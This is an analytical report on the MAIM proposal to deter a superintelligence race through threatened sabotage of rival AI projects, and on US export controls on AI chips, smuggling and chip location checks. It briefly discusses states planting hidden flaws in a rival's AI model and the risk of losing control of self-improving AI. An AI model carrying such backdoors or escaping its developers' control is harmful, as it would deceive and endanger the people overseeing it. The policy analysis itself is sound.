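The Pentagon was able to exclude Anthropic because other American companies had comparable models. Even then, the change took about half a year, during a war. Most governments have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction and would have to choose another foreign supplier. On 27 November Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, a battlefield analysis system from the American company Palantir. Its defence minister said that Poland would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that this does not settle who writes and updates the software. Poland cannot order Palantir to keep improving it.

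## The proposal to deter an AI race by threatening sabotage

China and Russia could not count on American goodwill if an American developer built an AI system far beyond anything they had. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that a state that fears domination will sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, and that the threat of sabotage can keep states from racing in the first place. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

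The idea of bombing data centres to stop dangerous AI predates MAIM. In *Time* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. If a country outside the agreement violated it, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes him. Yudkowsky wanted force to back an agreement, whereas MAIM can start without one because each state would act out of fear for itself.

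### The argument and its safeguards

The case for MAIM has four premises:

- A state that alone controls superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, could overwhelm its rivals, so a decisive lead threatens their survival.
- The rivals can see such a project coming.
- They can disable it at a cost they would accept to avoid domination.
- Because every state knows this, none makes a bid for dominance.

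The decisive lead would come from an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. A small head start could then quickly become a large one. Rivals would have reason to fear the project even if they trusted its owner, because the owner might lose control of the AI it produced.

A state that decides to interfere would escalate in steps, starting with covert sabotage that spoils training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against assets unrelated to AI. According to MIRI, escalating slowly gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether the milder measures were enough.

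Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to make this standoff less dangerous. They propose that states tell each other which projects would provoke them, and accept inspections so that nobody sabotages a data centre that only runs a consumer service. According to the summary in Arnold (2025), *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, they would have states build AI data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill few civilians. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

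Russia and the UAE are planning to protect their data centres, rather than leave them exposed as the proposal advises, because they worry about ordinary wartime attacks. An owner cannot easily do both, because a cluster exposed enough to reassure one nuclear power is also exposed to every other enemy whose weapons can reach it.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in the spring of 2025 and could very likely steal the weights of a leading American model if it wanted to. They also think states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a rival with better AI. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The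 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), believes that countermeasures could defeat an AI-enabled first strike and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that even where AI is brilliant, people still have to validate its discoveries and manufacture its designs, which can take years. On that view, no single moment would let one state impose its will on the rest.

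Hendrycks and Khoja reply that how close the race has been recently proves little, because a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. They say that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This is a good argument for caution, but the companies' plans are weaker evidence of what will happen, because their executives raise money on the prospect of a recursion.

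MAIM depends on a recursion slow enough for rivals to detect but fast enough to be decisive. If it took days, as MIRI thinks possible, rivals would have no time to respond, and if it took decades, they could keep up and there would be nothing to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall between months and years. Delaney, who reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise thinks this range gives China time to notice and respond.

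Deterrence, however, depends more on what governments believe than on who is right. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more inclined than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. As of October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors found that China did not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence. A government that does not expect a rival to dominate it has little reason to risk a war to prevent that. One alarming demonstration could change this, and Rendall and his colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

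### What a rival can see

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks MAIM could fail because it is hard to tell from outside what a cluster is training. He argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although both countries had been watching each other's AI industries for years. DeepSeek had spent much less than American developers did on frontier models and credited part of its success to better algorithms.

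Progress may also come in bursts too short for spies and inspectors to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying itself adds to the tension, because information about a rival's progress can also help a government catch up. The rival therefore has good reason to treat all spying as attempted theft.

Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was rushing to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act until it was too late. Each side would know that the other could attack by mistake, which gives both a reason to attack first.

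Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes every AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without the proposal. But an open policy of sabotage adds to the danger, because each side must keep attacks ready and hide whatever might draw one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr later quoted, in their RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), published within weeks of the proposal.

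Even a state with excellent intelligence would have to decide what counts as provocation. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, the launch of a nuclear weapon. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no equivalent, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as the red line and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI only assists people. The boundary is unclear in practice, because AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues consider arguably an early stage of the recursion. A foreign government would have to judge how much of a company's research still needed humans. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that its abilities can keep growing after training.

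Hendrycks and Khoja do not think red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example: Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

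These comparisons are imperfect. Anyone who attacks a power grid or flies a warplane into foreign airspace knows the act is hostile and can refrain. A company that improves its models is doing its ordinary business, and it cannot tell from a vague threat how much improvement is too much.

Inspections would help with all of this, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, predicts that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept them. MIRI objects that this reasoning is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something other than a dangerous AI project, but that would be blackmail, and the target would have good reason to resist. MIRI would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe far more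 easily than a research programme. However, a line drawn there would also hold back harmless uses of AI.

### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already disrupt frontier AI. The hardware costs billions and sits in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The 2026 strikes in the Gulf and Russia confirmed that even drones can disable data centres.

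Stopping a superpower's AI programme would take more than damaging a few buildings. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might need far fewer hits to interrupt one training run, because each run uses one or a few sites. But a developer with several sites can continue elsewhere, so the attacker must hit more targets to cause a longer delay.

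MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project rather than defeat it. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Malware that destroys hardware would have to work on different machines run by different companies, whose staff could cut the power before it spread far. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides' progress but did not stop it. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players can only discover what a game's designers made possible.

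Sabotage can also work by making a government doubt an AI model. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The American government might then be afraid to use the model in weapons or military planning, and a decisive advantage would have to come from those uses. A false claim would take almost no effort, but developers would learn to discount such claims if China made them often.

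Wildeford and Delaney mainly object that the target can deter the saboteur. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not require anyone to know who was responsible, since unexplained failures slow a project just as well. That is true of covert sabotage, but a state can hardly launch missiles anonymously. Developers also recover most easily from the methods that carry the least risk of retaliation.

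### When a strike pays

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these disagreements fit together. A state gains from striking only if

q × d × L > C

where q is the chance that the rival's project would prove decisive, d is the share of that risk a strike removes, L is the loss if the rival wins and C is the expected cost of retaliation. With q = 0.1, d = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 5, the strike prevents an expected loss of 3 at a cost of 5. The state does not strike.

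| Illustrative case | q | d | L | q × d × L | C | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 | 5 | No |
| The project looks more likely to be decisive | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| The strike is more effective | 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Defeat looks worse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 200 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Covert cyberattack | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Missiles against a nuclear power | 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 | 6 | 30 | No |
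| The same missiles, with a likely winner as the target | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100 | 36 | 30 | Yes |

With the other numbers held fixed, the answer reverses if q rises above about 0.17, d rises above 0.5, L rises above about 167, or C falls below 3. The covert cyberattack is worthwhile even though it removes only a tenth of the risk, because the attacker expects little retaliation, so a state would probably start at the bottom of the ladder. Firing missiles at a nuclear power is worthwhile only if the attacker thinks the project is more likely than not to be decisive.

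The answer is very sensitive to bad intelligence. Suppose that one project in ten is dangerous, and that a spy agency raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous projects but also for 20% of harmless ones. After an alarm, the project has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, chance of being dangerous. With the other numbers from the starting case, the expected benefit of a strike rises to about 9, well above the cost of 5. The state would attack after every alarm, and more than two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. Because each attack would be rational, better information might solve Arnold's problem, but better judgement in a crisis would not.

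Timing can also force a state to decide whether to attack. Suppose q is already 0.2, so that a strike is barely worthwhile, and the rival will finish moving its cluster underground within a year. The move will reduce d to 0.1, and a strike will then no longer be worthwhile even if q has doubled to 0.4. A state that sees the construction has to attack soon or give up the option. This is the best reason for the advice against hardening. Once the work is finished, though, the low value of d discourages an attack, because a strike would achieve so little. A state that wants to harden its clusters is therefore safest if it does so long before anyone fears them.

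The fear of retaliation works differently in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two mathematically. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the cost of acting. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 if π is 0.5, and more than 9,100 if π is 0.1. The threshold also rises with D, so a first strike becomes less attractive as the expected damage from a nuclear war grows.

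In the model, there is no such restraint in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A state that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely, because its rival can still go ahead, so the size of the possible disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. MAIM is meant to restore a restraint by threatening the racing state with a loss it could avoid by waiting.

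### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest real evidence of how much a strike reduces a danger and for how long.

Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor succeeded as a raid, and Iraq never got the reactor working. But Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, with far more people and money. After the 1991 Gulf War, which was fought over Kuwait rather than the weapons programme, inspectors found that the programme was much larger than foreign governments had suspected. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened the effort to build one, but it did make the programme harder to detect.

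Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium, so the attack probably delayed enrichment by between a few months and two years. It killed nobody and did not lead to war. Stuxnet resembles the covert cyberattack in the table, which has a small benefit and a small downside.

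In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the enrichment plants. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attackers had damaged the programme but could no longer monitor much of it. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months after the strikes.

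Each attack seems to have delayed the target's nuclear program by between a few months and a few years, except the one on Osirak, which may have either slowed Iraq's program or sped it up. Two of the three attacks were followed by more secrecy. Attacks were not the only cause of the secrecy, since Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow in secret before either was attacked. But a state that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide what it values, and would be quick to end the inspections that MAIM needs.

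### How clusters differ from enrichment plants

A cluster is in some ways an easier target than a uranium enrichment plant. Iran could fit its Fordow plant inside a mountain because centrifuges need little space and power, but a frontier cluster needs a lot of both. Iran could also build its own replacement centrifuges, whereas very few countries can make advanced AI chips.

Delay also matters more in an AI race than in a nuclear programme, because a nuclear weapon that arrives two years late still deters an invasion. If one country leads in AI by six months, a six-month delay erases its lead, provided its rival keeps working. This may be the best argument for MAIM, since it means sabotage could succeed without destroying a programme. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it causes a delay of at least six months. But a country far behind, such as Russia, would gain little from delaying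 an American project unless it could keep delaying it.

In other ways a cluster is a much worse target. Copies of a model's weights can outlast any one site, whereas enriched uranium is a physical stock that an attacker can bury or destroy. Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a stock close to weapons grade is hard to explain as fuel for a power station. They have no comparable way to measure whether a training run is dangerous. As Wildeford and Delaney note, most governments also regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as governments understand the danger. They say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, though international law does not currently support that view.

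The greatest difference between these precedents and MAIM is that an attack on the American or Chinese AI programme would be an attack on a nuclear power. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked them. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The precedents therefore support a strong state's threat to sabotage a weak one much better than they support the mutual threat between equals that gives MAIM its name.

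### Whether anyone would stop racing

Even fairly effective sabotage could fail as a deterrent, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it. Rehman and his co-authors therefore doubt that the threat would persuade anyone to stop. In the starting case above, a racer that expects a strike still has a 7% chance of success, against none if it stops. If it values victory at 100, racing is worthwhile unless the expense of the project and the harm from its consequences together exceed 7 on the same scale. Mazarr points out that the racer may also hope to finish first and use its new system to block the attack.

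To change that calculation, a rival would have to threaten something beyond the project. MIRI calls this a shift from deterrence by denial, which makes an act unlikely to succeed, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the actor even if the act succeeds. Punishment is more dangerous because it means attacking things that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI allows that cautious leaders might give up without the threat of punishment if they were nearly certain to lose a huge investment, but sabotage would have to be much more reliable than it has been against nuclear programmes.

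Hendrycks and Khoja argue for a more modest aim: even if a rival keeps racing, the threat can push it towards slower and safer development and make it spend money on protection. If the rival also rejects negotiations and ignores milder sabotage, they argue, other states will know that it is hostile and can prepare. They do not believe a state would continue after all this, but they offer little evidence. Unless the rival does stop, MAIM can slow a race and help states learn about the other side, but it can't prevent the race.

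Delaney estimates probabilities for the main steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

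On the same estimates, the chance of serious Chinese sabotage is 42%, before considering the American response. Subtracting the 25% chance of success leaves a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. This need not mean war, but it is the most dangerous outcome, and it is two-thirds as likely as success. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and the result is very sensitive to them. Lowering each estimate by ten points would reduce the chance of success to 15%, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39%.

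Two RAND proposals are instead meant to remove the temptation to strike. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and stay roughly level in AI. Because neither would fully trust the promise, he also wants each to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail, while MAIM needs both to believe that one would work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes to deter conflict by making AI systems resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

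In the inequality, both proposals lower d, the share of the risk that a strike removes. They require less of governments than MAIM does, because a state can protect its own data centres without its rival's consent or an agreed red line. Neither proposal is meant to slow AI development, as Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly of theirs. Rendall and colleagues consider losing control of superintelligence a grave danger in its own right, and protecting a cluster from missiles does not reduce that danger. Hidden and scattered clusters would also be harder to inspect if the two governments later decided to slow down together.

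## American export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's training clusters without using force, by requiring export licences for advanced AI chips and usually refusing them. The government can reverse a refusal that proves mistaken, but the policy depends on factories in other countries.

### How a chip is made, and who can withhold it

NVIDIA designs most of the world's AI chips, and its best-known competitor is AMD, another American company. Neither owns a factory that could make the chips, so they send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds up the circuits on silicon discs in hundreds of steps. In the most demanding of these, a lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the disc. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells machines that use it. Older machines, which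 use deep ultraviolet light, can make patterns almost as fine by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips.

The processor also needs memory fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it.

| Step | Dominant firms | Home governments | Main Chinese firm |
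|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA, AMD | United States | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | None at the leading edge |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | ChangXin |

The United States applies its controls to the foreign firms in the table through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it control some products made entirely abroad if their makers used American technology. ASML and TSMC comply partly because they need American software and components. The Dutch government has also kept ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, so Chinese factories have to use an older type.

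### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and interconnect speed. NVIDIA responded with chips for China, such as the H800, whose slower links kept them within the limits. Slower links hamper a large cluster but leave it usable. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, replaced the interconnect test with a limit on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Performance density is arithmetic speed relative to the chip's area, so the limit also catches small chips that a buyer could combine. BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries.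 NVIDIA then designed the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which suited it better to running models than to training them. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a tiered system that favoured 18 countries and limited how many chips many others could receive. The rule also covered the weights of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's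 AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

The new administration was also inconsistent about China. It stopped NVIDIA's sales of the H20 chip there in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December President Trump announced that the company could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip about 18 months behind NVIDIA's best.

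### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Under its notice in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will deny them. The change applies to chips below two limits, one on memory speed and one on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200, like the H100, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, which is below the limit of 21,000.

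Under the conditions of sale, China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do, and the sales must not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The American government takes 25% of the sales revenue.

By then the American government was more eager for the sales than the Chinese government was. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Commerce Department approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese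 companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. It also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, since the H200s had to pass through the United States on their way to China. In mid-July more buyers had licences but shipments were still minimal, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That may explain why so many were in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. About 600,000 H200s there were awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia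 stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. At $25,000 or more each, those chips would be worth at least $15 billion. NVIDIA reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. Either the estimate is too high or it includes many chips that NVIDIA had not yet counted as sold in that quarter.

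On 17 November NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and did not explain why. By then China had largely refused to accept them, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The small number of H200s in China is therefore weak evidence of how well American controls work.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

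The United States has used the same licences to extract promises from the United Arab Emirates. In a May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

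The rules of November 2026 require a licence for chips going to the UAE unless all parties to the transaction are preapproved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The UAE also falls under a new worldwide limit on how much computing power a data centre may rent to Chinese companies. A campus built in phases needs more chips for each phase, so the United States will have a say in the remaining 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi project for years. The United States will also have more sites to inspect if the UAE spreads the project across the country to protect it from Iran.

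### Smuggling

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One was Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. A November 2025 indictment alleged a smuggling route through Thailand and Malaysia. These are accusations, but other cases have ended in convictions. In 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each.

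The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. The office of Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the same price, eight deals of $100 million would supply about 27,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is right, smugglers brought in more chips that year than the 100,000 in the largest cluster of September 2024, though the smuggled chips were spread among many buyers.

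BIS relies heavily on exporters to check their customers and has little means of tracking chips after the sale. The controls depend on someone being able to verify where chips end up and detect diversion through third countries, but, as Ansari points out, they provide no way to do either. A bill the Senate passed in 2026 would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their reports. Informants are useful because large-scale smuggling requires many people, including brokers, freight agents and engineers.

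### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips legally by renting them in other countries. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about 3 GW of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

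BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was a service and not an export, but it changed course in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. That limit equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. A customer with that many chips would need more than 50 years to complete the training run in the earlier worked example, so the limit allows small projects but rules out frontier training.

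Splitting the work among several buildings does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share a workload. A customer who rents a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers will be harder to notice, since no provider sees the customer's total. Such a customer could run trained models but would struggle to train a large one, because the providers' chips lack fast links to one another.

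The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. The bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cost NVIDIA between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue the following year. NVIDIA replied that other customers would buy the chips. If Jefferies is roughly right, this trade was several times larger than the licensed sales to China, which were less than $10 billion a year at the autumn rate.

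The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its rules have always covered chips bought mainly for a Chinese renter, and it tells companies that read them differently to report themselves. Operators of data centres outside the United States may doubt that BIS can tell them whom to serve, but they need its permission to buy more chips.

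### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let an exporter or a government check that a chip is still in the country it was sold to. In the strictest version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

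Suppose a chip was sold to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. The chip's reply to the server could arrive after as little as 3 milliseconds, or perhaps 10 on a real network. If someone had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can seem closer only if someone has extracted its key and answers from another machine. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or in China, and an inspector would have to find out which.

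With this, officials would learn within days that a shipment had gone missing, whereas a smuggling investigation may take years. It would not show who was using the chip, so it would not address rented access. It also would not help with chips already in China.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this kind for exported AI chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Periodic audits at the customer's site could be enough. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year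 to impose the requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that of course the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but it later lent support to his account when it said on 30 November that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use software that can track where its processors are.

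In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. None of the three was law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, including deep ultraviolet lithography machines. As introduced in April, it gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States imposed its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The December version still begins with negotiations but would let ASML and others service restricted machines in China with American permission.

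### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese companies have far fewer chips than they want, which is why they pay smugglers or rent computers in Malaysia. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has roughly four-fifths of the H100's speed, so a year's production would equal about 480,000 H100s. The largest American data centre alone had the equivalent of 760,000 in May 2026. Huawei may have missed or beaten its plan, and other Chinese firms also make AI chips, but the difference in scale is large.

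The difference between the models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers can compensate for a lack of chips with better algorithms, many of them published, and with rented or smuggled chips. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted NVIDIA chips. The seven-month gap does not measure the effect of the controls, since China might have been behind anyway. The shortage is probably more visible in how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, neither of which affects a comparison of the best models.

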